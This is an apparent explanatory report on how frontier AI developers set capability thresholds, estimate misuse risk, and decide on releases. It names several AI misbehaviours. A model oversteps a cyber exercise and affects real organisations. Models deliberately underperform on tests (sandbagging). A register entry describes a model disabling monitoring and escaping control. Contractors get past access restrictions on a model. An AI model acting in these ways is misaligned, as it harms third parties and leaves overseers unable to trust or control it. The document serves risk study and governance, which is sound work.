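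| Anthropic, novel weapons | Let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release |
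| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making one without human help | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before release |
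| Google DeepMind, critical level | Help the same actors enough to add "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | The same, with a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and stronger security against theft |

Google DeepMind's critical level concerns attackers with modest resources, so it is closer to the other two companies' lower thresholds than to their higher ones. The terms "critical" and "Critical" are therefore not equivalent.

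Anthropic commits to less at its novel-weapons threshold than it recommends for the industry. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic itself commits to extending protections at least as strong as those it already applies to non-novel weapons.

Anthropic has come fairly close to publishing a KCI. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding holes in its chemical and biological filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. This is a measurement against a target set in advance, but it measures how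 well Anthropic searches for weaknesses, and a KCI for the worked example would have to measure how many attackers get through.

The second domain all three companies cover is AI research. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up progress so much that other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

| Company and threshold | What counts as crossing | What crossing it triggers |
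|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logging and AI analysis of all critical development work, alignment tests, risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | The model is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
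| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown for example by a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Security level 4, which Google says the whole field must adopt, and the same safety case |

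Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires that the speed-up has already happened. This makes the level easy to verify, but a company that waits for the evidence will have used the model for some time before protecting it. Anthropic's wording covers a doubling that the company observes or expects, so Anthropic can act earlier on weaker evidence.

### How Anthropic rewrote two thresholds in 2026

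On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), under which a model crossed the new threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

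This could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Version 3.1, in April, specified the first. The difference is large because doubling the amount of research does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which companies use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means making two such years of progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

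Version 3.4, in July, changed the threshold so that the pace of progress must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained pace it has ever seen without such help. The second condition excludes a case in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, perhaps because the easy ideas had run out, and AI tools brought it back up to the old pace. AI would then be doubling the speed of research, but Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. The threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process in which faster progress leads to still faster progress.

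This threshold is a sensible definition of a runaway process, but it is less suitable as a measure of how much a company depends on its models, since AI could account for half of all progress without crossing it. The separate test of whether models could replace the entire research staff covers only the extreme case.

The revisions did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. Zinner recounts that by early November the company was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on future models. It could do this because the definition includes the word "expect".

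Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold in May. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The current version covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to make a weapon whose potential consequences are at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

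The revision makes the threshold stricter in one way and looser in another. A weapon as harmful as COVID-19 now counts, whereas before it had to be far worse. But a model that gives a team of experts substantial help without replacing a top specialist could have crossed the old threshold and may not cross the new one. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to follow the actual danger more closely, and the scarcity of specialists plausibly does limit who can build such weapons. Without a published risk model, outsiders can't check whether the two changes cancel out.

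### Risk tiers and safety margins in the EU Code

Companies can follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, companies that sign the Code must write down criteria for accepting what it calls systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. They then use those criteria to decide whether to go on developing, selling or using a model.

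For each such risk, the criteria are normally risk tiers. The company must define the tiers by what a model can do, though it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk itself. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also justify why a model that meets the criteria poses an acceptable risk, both for each danger separately and overall. The bands in the virology table would satisfy most of these requirements if a model scored below 80%.

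CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose the acceptable level themselves but must define it beforehand, so they can't adjust it to suit a particular release. This restriction is useful, but it doesn't prevent a company from choosing a lax level to begin with.

When a company applies its criteria, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a safety margin. The margin has to suit the risk in question and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainty in three things:

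- The sources of risk, for example because users find ways to make the model more capable after its release.
- The assessment, for example because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments have been wrong before.
- The safeguards, which attackers may get around or disable.

The Code does not set a size for the margin. In the worked example, a company might assume that after release, better tools could double the help the model gives, that its tests might understate that help by half, and that real attackers might beat its safeguards five times as often as its testers do. Multiplying these factors gives a margin of 2 × 2 × 5 = 20. The measured failure rate would then have to be at most 1 in 20,000 attempts instead of 1 in 1,000.

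Multiplying the three factors assumes that all three estimates are wrong at once, which could happen if the errors have a common cause. For example, testers who lack the skill to bring out a model's full abilities probably also lack the skill to defeat its filters. A company that leaves out one of the factors should have evidence that its estimate for that factor is sound.

Companies can also set a margin on capabilities by applying safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scaling (roughly, the computing power used to train a model) between current models and a dangerous capability. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer and that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It replaced the figure with a general requirement to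 informally estimate how further development would affect capabilities.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to flag models whose successors might reach those levels before the next full assessment. It considers weaknesses in its safeguards separately, when it reviews the remaining risk. It publishes no number for the margin it leaves for capability growth or for safeguard weaknesses.

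### What capability thresholds miss

A capability threshold does not account for the number of attackers. If attempts in the worked example rose from five a year to fifty, the risk would rise tenfold while the model's test score stayed the same. A capability threshold also leaves out what a model tends to do and what people let it do. Anthropic partly addresses this with its threshold for misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend. The threshold covers systems that are capable of subterfuge, are relied on heavily, and have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

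The wording of many thresholds also leaves room for disagreement. One assessor might think a model "significantly" helps novices if it doubles their chance of success, while another might require a tenfold increase. The requirements for safeguards are no more precise. A LessWrong critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide, which leaves little to hold the company to. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, considers the latest version an improvement but finds that it still depends on Google's internal judgement. Even with a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive unpublished data, METR could only call it plausible that the July models had crossed the automated-research threshold.

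Loosely worded limits can adapt as tests and risks change. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each change, and because a test chosen in advance may miss an emerging danger. A rule that names one benchmark and one score would be easy to enforce but might soon be irrelevant. A company could keep the general wording and, before testing each model, publish the results it would count as crossing the limit. It would keep most of its flexibility, and a bad result would be much harder to reinterpret.

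Companies can also move a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it made that ability a "checkpoint" for further testing instead, because it no longer thought the level it had first chosen was dangerous enough to justify those safeguards. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the threats its next security standard had to protect against, and later that month it first applied the standard to a model. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Fortune reported that it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. Google DeepMind still has a critical level for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. Google may also reset an alert threshold that a model has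 reached if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

Any of these changes may have been right, and a policy that nobody could correct would be worse. Anthropic also publishes a log of its revisions, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on both of the thresholds the company had just rewritten. But outsiders cannot easily tell a justified correction from a convenient one. A partial remedy would be to judge the next model under both the old and new wording and publish both results. If the model crossed only the old threshold, readers would know that the revision had changed the outcome.

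Finally, tests saturate, which means that models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish between them. In the virology table, the top band assumes that a model adds at most 1 in 100 to each group's chance of success. The test can't show whether a model that scores 97% adds that much or 1 in 10, in which case its safeguards would have to fail at most once in 100,000 attempts. Until the company has a harder test, it must rely on expert opinion or assume the worst.

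In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported that after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. The cautious response is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever nobody can rule it out. This works well for lower thresholds, but at the highest one it leaves a company with no further limit. The EU Code requires companies to keep a tier that their models have not reached. OpenAI has only two, High and Critical, so if it treated Critical as reached, it would have to define a new tier above it.

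## Estimating how large the risk is

The worked example for biological attacks assumed that five groups a year try to misuse a model, and that the model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. A real company has to work out which routes to harm need an estimate, and then estimate figures like these.

### Finding the risks

Companies can begin with published lists of risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects a large number of possible and observed risks, many of which overlap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* uses it to show how varied the risks are. More specialised lists cover chatbots, mental health or deepfakes. Ziosi and colleagues note that, despite these lists, most organisations don't go through misuse scenarios systematically.

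Open-ended testing can find dangers that aren't on any list. Testers receive access to the model and a broad goal, such as getting it to help with something harmful, and follow up whatever looks promising. The results depend heavily on who the testers are. A team of programmers will find software problems but may not recognise a dangerous answer about chemistry.

A company can also work backward from a harm. It might start from "a city's hospitals can't treat patients for a week", list what could cause that (an attack on their computers, a long power cut, an epidemic), and ask how its model could contribute to each cause. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a search forward from the model to possible harms. It sorts hazards by what a model can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society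 it could affect. Assessors consider harm from both competence and incompetence, since a model might help a poisoner if it is good at medicine or harm patients who trust it if it is bad at medicine.

The findings go into a risk register, of which a few invented entries might look like this:

| Hazard | What could happen | Harm | Safeguards in place | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model explains laboratory methods in virology | A group uses it to make a dangerous virus | An epidemic | Filter on answers, account bans | Virology test, expert review |
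| The model writes and runs software with little supervision | Criminals use it to break into companies | Stolen data, ransom payments | Monitoring of accounts | Cybersecurity tests, incident reports |
| The model works on the company's own computers | It disables monitoring and escapes control | Unknown, possibly extreme | Restricted access, logs | Simulated tests only |

Each entry in the register also needs a date and a person responsible for it, because otherwise the register may soon describe a model the company no longer uses.

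A risk register can easily grow too long for anyone to estimate every entry. For cyberattacks alone, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* counts 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. SaferAI, the research organisation that developed the method, picks a small set to represent the rest, based on past incidents, plausibility and how much AI is likely to help the attacker. It admits that this favours familiar attacks, but thinks the bias may be justified for a forecast of the next 12 months. The bias is harder to justify for a company whose worst risks would be new.

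### Risk models

The general formula for the risk from misuse resembles the one Anterola and colleagues used for cyberattacks, but it counts attackers separately from their attempts and divides each attack into steps:

expected yearly harm = sum over scenarios of (actors × attempts per actor × chance of passing every step × harm per success)

The chance that an attacker passes every step is the product of the chances for each step, each estimated assuming the attacker has passed the steps before it. To find the marginal risk, the company does this calculation with and without AI. The figures below are invented and cover one kind of cybercrime with three steps.

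| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then reaching valuable data | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then extorting a payment | 25% | 30% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $81 million |

None of the six inputs rises by more than half, yet the harm roughly quadruples, so looking at each step separately could make AI's effect seem small. The breakdown also shows which input a safeguard would change. For instance, banning accounts reduces the number of attempts, and a filter lowers the chance of passing a particular step.

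Splitting a scenario into more steps makes each question narrower and easier to match to a test. But every split leaves out routes that nobody listed, and experts who answer narrow questions may each imagine a different attack. Multiplying their answers might then produce an estimate that fits no attack that could really happen. SaferAI therefore stops splitting a step once an expert can estimate it.

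### What nuclear engineers learned from estimating accidents

American regulators once argued that a reactor's physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that severe accidents were improbable, which required estimating their probability. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex system.

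An event tree starts with a failure and traces what could follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 50 when that happens, and the containment building fails one time in 20 after that. Each safety system splits the path in two, with one branch for success and one for failure. Along the branch where everything fails, the yearly chance of a radioactive release is 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/20, or one in a million.

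A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes, and could produce the figure of one in 50 for the emergency cooling. Suppose the cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or their shared power supply fails. If each pump independently fails one time in 10, both fail one time in 100. If the power supply also fails one time in 100, the cooling fails about one time in 50. A third pump would reduce the chance of all the pumps failing to one in 1,000, but the cooling would still fail about one time in 90, because all three pumps need the same power supply.

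The Reactor Safety Study drew intense criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that most of the danger came from seemingly minor failures rather than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year developed largely from such minor failures. The study was therefore useful even though its probabilities were doubtful, and it gave critics specific assumptions to correct.

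AI developers can't simply copy the method. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can divide a power grid, but not a neural network, into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in ways nobody put on the tree. Models of misuse partly avoid this problem by breaking down the attacker's actions instead of the AI's inner workings. They treat the AI as a factor that changes the attacker's chances at each step.

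### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI tried its method on cybercrime first. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how insurers in that field already want risk expressed in money, although data is scarce and attacks can spread from one system to another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. The table gives the estimated effect of the best AI available in October 2025.

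| Attacker | Attack | Expected yearly damage | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Invoice fraud by email | Higher (largest rise) | Higher |
| One to three people | Data theft and extortion | Higher | Not higher |
| One to three people | Stealing logins to sell | Higher | Higher |
| Group of about ten | Overloading a company's online services | Higher | Higher |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware against a small firm | Higher | Higher |
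| Group of about ten | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower | Higher |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a small utility | Higher | Higher |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a large utility | Higher | Higher |
| Most capable states | Espionage | Lower | Not higher |

For the baselines, the researchers used official reports, security companies' data and case studies, mostly from before criminals made much use of AI. An expert then reviewed each baseline. To test this review, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch large errors, but those who see a finished figure may still stay too close to it.

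Estimating how AI changes each input was harder. No test measures this directly, so the researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of 40 real software flaws), as key risk indicators. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For each chosen task, they asked experts to estimate the chance that the group would complete a given step with help from an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder. This method is called expert elicitation.

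Nine cybersecurity experts estimated ten inputs to a risk model of ransomware attacks on small firms. They did this for five levels of AI capability, making 50 estimates each. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then answered again. This takes so much expert time that the researchers did it for only one of the nine risk models. For the other eight, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different cybersecurity experts.

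A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's range, and calculates the yearly damage. After many runs, the results show how likely different amounts of damage are. Using one expert per run keeps the values consistent, since someone who expects AI to help attackers a great deal at one step will probably expect the same at others.

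Multiplying the best guesses could give a very misleading answer. Suppose an attack usually costs its victim $100,000 but has a 10% chance of costing $5 million. The best guess is $100,000, but the average is $590,000. For 100 successful attacks a year, using the best guess would put the damage at $10 million instead of $59 million.

Expected damage rose in seven of the nine risk models with the AI of October 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. It was even higher with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both. Today's AI is probably closer to the hypothetical one, because by August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. No single input explained most of the increase in expected damage. In some scenarios AI mainly led to more attackers or attempts, and in others it made attacks more successful or more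 damaging.

The two decreases in the table are weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer. The simulated experts argued, plausibly, that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baselines, which removes the rare, very costly outcomes and lowers the average even if the typical attack is unchanged.

The simulated experts' estimates may have been too low elsewhere as well. On the one model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. At present, the models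 are more useful for comparing the steps of an attack and deciding where to add a safeguard or a better test.

### Estimates in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues don't try to give exact probabilities for dangers with little or no history. Assessors instead choose a band, such as between one in a million and one in 100,000, and write down their evidence and assumptions. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* summarises the method, they estimate the likelihood of a harmful scenario by multiplying three probabilities:

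P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

They then combine the likelihood with a severity band, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, to place the scenario on a ten-level scale. A workbook collects the results for all the scenarios into a report card. This method covers many more dangers than SaferAI's detailed models can, but less precisely. If the three probabilities are 1 in 4, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, their product is 2.5 in a million, and the scenario falls in the band from 1 to 10 in a million. A company with a limit of 5 in a million can't tell from the band alone whether it has met the limit.

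A grid that combines bands of likelihood and severity is a risk matrix, a common tool in many industries. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can rank risks in the wrong order. Take two invented risks on a grid with tenfold bands:

| | Yearly chance | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 9 in 10,000 | 900 | 0.81 |
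| Risk B | 11 in 10,000 | 110 | 0.12 |

Both fall in the severity band from 100 to 1,000 deaths, but B is just inside a higher likelihood band, so the matrix ranks it above A, even though A is almost seven times worse in expected deaths. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, which is the usual pattern for catastrophes.

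When the likelihood and severity bands of a risk matrix each span a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100 in expected harm. A company can reduce this problem by keeping the estimates behind each cell and using them, instead of the matrix, to compare risks that compete for money or attention. The matrix is then used only to sort a long register.

### A laboratory trial with novices

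Expert judgement is only a substitute for measuring how much a model helps people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public attempt to measure this for laboratory biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

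Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
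| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12% for the main measure. The AI group did get further through the procedures, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

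AI models had already beaten experts on written tests of similar knowledge, so these tests overstated how much a novice would gain. Novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong, and the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A company that uses virology test scores to estimate how much a model helps should therefore also have evidence from people.

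The null result does not rule out an effect, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is more useful for setting an upper bound on the effect. For the three central tasks together, the pooled analysis gave a best estimate of 1.32 times the chance of success and an upper bound of 2.35. Suppose five novice groups a year would each have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a biological attack without AI, and that these ratios apply to the whole plot, which is a large assumption. The best estimate then adds 1.6 in a million to the yearly risk, and the upper bound adds 6.8 in a million. If the company limits added yearly risk to 5 in a million, it would meet that limit under the best estimate but exceed it under the upper bound.

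The result is much weaker evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, because models, the tools around them and people's skill in using them all change. For example, errors with genetic sequences were one of the obstacles in the trial, and newer specialised systems already make fewer of them. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer. However, a real group would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

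The results appeared about six months after the trial ended. By late 2026, a company that relied on them would be using evidence about models more than a year old. Repeating the trial with each major model would be difficult because the trial takes months and developers release models faster than that. A more practical approach would be to run such trials regularly, use cheaper tests in between, and widen the safety margin as the last trial gets older.

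### How far to trust the estimates

The nine human experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack, and they disagreed more when the question involved a more capable AI. Some gave confident ranges that were far from everyone else's. One seemed to overlook the baseline and gave a figure only a third of it. Averaging such answers hides the disagreement, and the experts could be wrong even if they all agreed.

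Asking experts directly for the total yearly damage might be better. They could allow for effects that multiplying the inputs leaves out, such as more criminals taking up an attack because it has become profitable, or victims spending more on defence as their losses grow. In its models, SaferAI holds defences constant, doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, and assumes that attackers can get past the AI's safeguards, so someone could agree with every input and still reject the total.

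The argument for estimating each input separately is that it shows where people disagree, so a test can address that point. If two experts differ tenfold on the total risk, they may be picturing different attackers. A company could also ask experts to estimate the total directly, then compare their answer with the total calculated from the inputs. If the direct estimate is ten times the calculated one, the formula is probably missing something important.

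Even when experts don't converge, a range is enough to decide if it lies entirely above or below the limit. If the limit falls inside the range, the company can look for the input that contributes most to the range's width and spend its testing budget on that input. But a range covers only the uncertainty included in it. SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so they probably understate the risk when a few enormous losses account for most of the harm. The researchers recommend modelling those losses separately.

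Loss of control is harder to estimate than misuse. There is no accident record and no baseline risk without AI to compare against, and the formula requires the chance that a model would try to escape control, which nobody knows how to measure well. A company can instead assume that the model will certainly try, and estimate only whether it could succeed. If testers find that the model can defeat the company's monitoring at most one time in 10,000, the chance of success per attempt is at most 1 in 10,000. This method works while models are too weak to succeed. Once a model can usually defeat the monitoring, the upper bound is close to 100%, and the company again needs to know how likely the model is to try.

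Every estimate based on a test also assumes that the test showed what the model can do. Testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats this as a common cause of error, like the shared power supply in the reactor, because one misleading score would make every estimate based on it too low. Even a small chance that the model hid its abilities unnoticed could outweigh the calculated risk. Better ways to detect sandbagging would reduce that chance, but more experts and simulations wouldn't.

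The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports no consensus on what those are. The best way to choose between methods would be to test their predictions. Nuclear engineers could gradually check their estimates against records from operating reactors, and some AI estimates can be checked too. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks, a rise large enough for security firms to see in their data. Researchers could also publish predictions before a trial like the one with novices. Estimates for the rarest catastrophes will remain almost impossible to check this way, but if a method predicts ransomware attacks badly, there is little reason to trust its estimates for epidemics.

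## Reducing the risk and deciding whether to proceed

If a company's estimated risk exceeds its limit, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. It repeats this until the estimate is within the limit or it has no more safeguards to add.

In the earlier example, the developer's model carried a risk of 14 in a million a year from biological attacks, and the developer's share of the acceptable risk was 5 in a million. Suppose a filter on virology questions halves the risk to 7 in a million, which is still too high. The developer then reserves detailed answers for laboratories it has checked, and the estimate falls to 3 in a million, which is under the limit. But if the developer keeps a safety margin of two, it has to treat the estimate as 6 in a million and reduce the risk further.

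| What the company finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The remaining risk is below the limit, with the margin included | Proceed |
| The risk is below the limit only for some users or some uses | Restrict the release to those |
| The risk is above the limit, but a better safeguard is within reach | Delay until the safeguard is ready |
| The risk is above the limit and no adequate safeguard is in sight | Stop |

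A model that a company never releases still poses some risk, because someone could steal it and employees may keep using it.

### What the measures do

Some measures protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. A thief with the weights can run the model without the company's filters or account bans, so one theft can defeat several safeguards at once. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment, Mowshowitz objects that the company's security standard still excludes attacks by states.

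Filters, account bans and identity checks prevent misuse only if requests pass through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filtering. According to Mowshowitz, the chats came from about 50,000 people giving feedback on the models, and skipped the filters because they were labelled for internal use. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, but 1% of requests never reach it, the true failure rate is about 11 in 1,000, and a company that tests only the filter won't find out. Anthropic thought the gap had probably done little harm, and was more worried that there might be others like it.

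A company can also make the model itself safer through its choice of training data and the behaviour it rewards, but mistakes in training can have the opposite effect. While training the model that became Mythos 5, Anthropic used a dataset meant to teach it to report its own bad behaviour, but because of a bug, the dataset also taught the bad behaviour. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the error. This was the right decision because nobody can fully check what a model has kept from a bad dataset.

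The remaining measures limit the damage after something has gone wrong. They include isolated computers for testing, logs that let investigators reconstruct what a model did, and ways to shut the model down quickly.

### Holding back the Mythos models

Anthropic's Mythos models show how a company can restrict a release first and widen it later. In March 2026, after a data leak revealed the first of them, Anthropic said that early-access customers were already trying it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). By late April the model, Claude Mythos Preview, was available only to selected defenders of computer systems under Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic said it restricted access because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview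 Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*).

In its assessment that month, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but said the model sometimes took worrying actions. Even a model that behaves well on its own can give criminals too much help.

By June, Anthropic had a successor in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The system card, the document that accompanies a release, describes Fable 5 as the form for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. The general public got a model of this class some months after the first defenders did, and in a more restricted form.

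The restriction did not prevent every problem. Mowshowitz recounts that a few contractors found a way to obtain a key to Mythos Preview, which let them talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. More trouble came when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Limiting access to a short list of approved users protects the public from misuse, but does much less to prevent harm from a model that oversteps during a test.

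Anthropic also has a stronger model, which it calls Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release, though safety may not be the reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives no safety reason, and Anthropic describes Model 2 as an exploratory version that it never meant to release. Anthropic still has to assess the model's risk because its staff use it, after a review that comes before wide internal use.

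### Safety cases and checklists

Before proceeding, a company has to explain why it believes the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers in several industries do this with a safety case, a document that makes a claim, presents evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the claim. A short safety case for the developer above might read as follows.

- The claim is that the model adds no more than 5 in a million a year to the risk of a biological attack.
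- The argument is that an attacker must use either the company's service or a stolen copy, and that the risks from these two routes add up to less than the limit.
- The evidence consists of simulated plots against the safeguards, records showing that every request passes through the filter, and the results of hiring people to try to steal the model.

A checklist of thresholds is simpler. It might record that the model scored 58% on a virology test, below the 60% threshold, and so passes. Two people using the same checklist will usually reach the same answer, and neither can easily explain away a bad score.

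A checklist can miss a problem like the contractor traffic, because the company ticks the box if the filter performs well in tests. In a safety case, the claim that the filter protects the public depends on a second claim, that requests go through it, and a reviewer can ask for proof. But this works only if the writer or the reviewer thinks of the second claim. The people who write a safety case also usually want to release the model, and a long argument gives them more chances to persuade themselves that it is safe. The two methods work better together, using fixed thresholds to decide when a model needs a full safety case.

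Anthropic's documents are close to safety cases but lack an argument that the risk meets a level fixed in advance. In October 2025, the company published a trial version on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found this risk very low but "not fully negligible". They called the document a risk report because it lacked that argument.

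### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published its first full Risk Report in February 2026 and expected to issue a new one every three to six months. The second appeared on 14 August, runs to 186 pages, and describes the situation as of 15 July. It covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and covers other models briefly.

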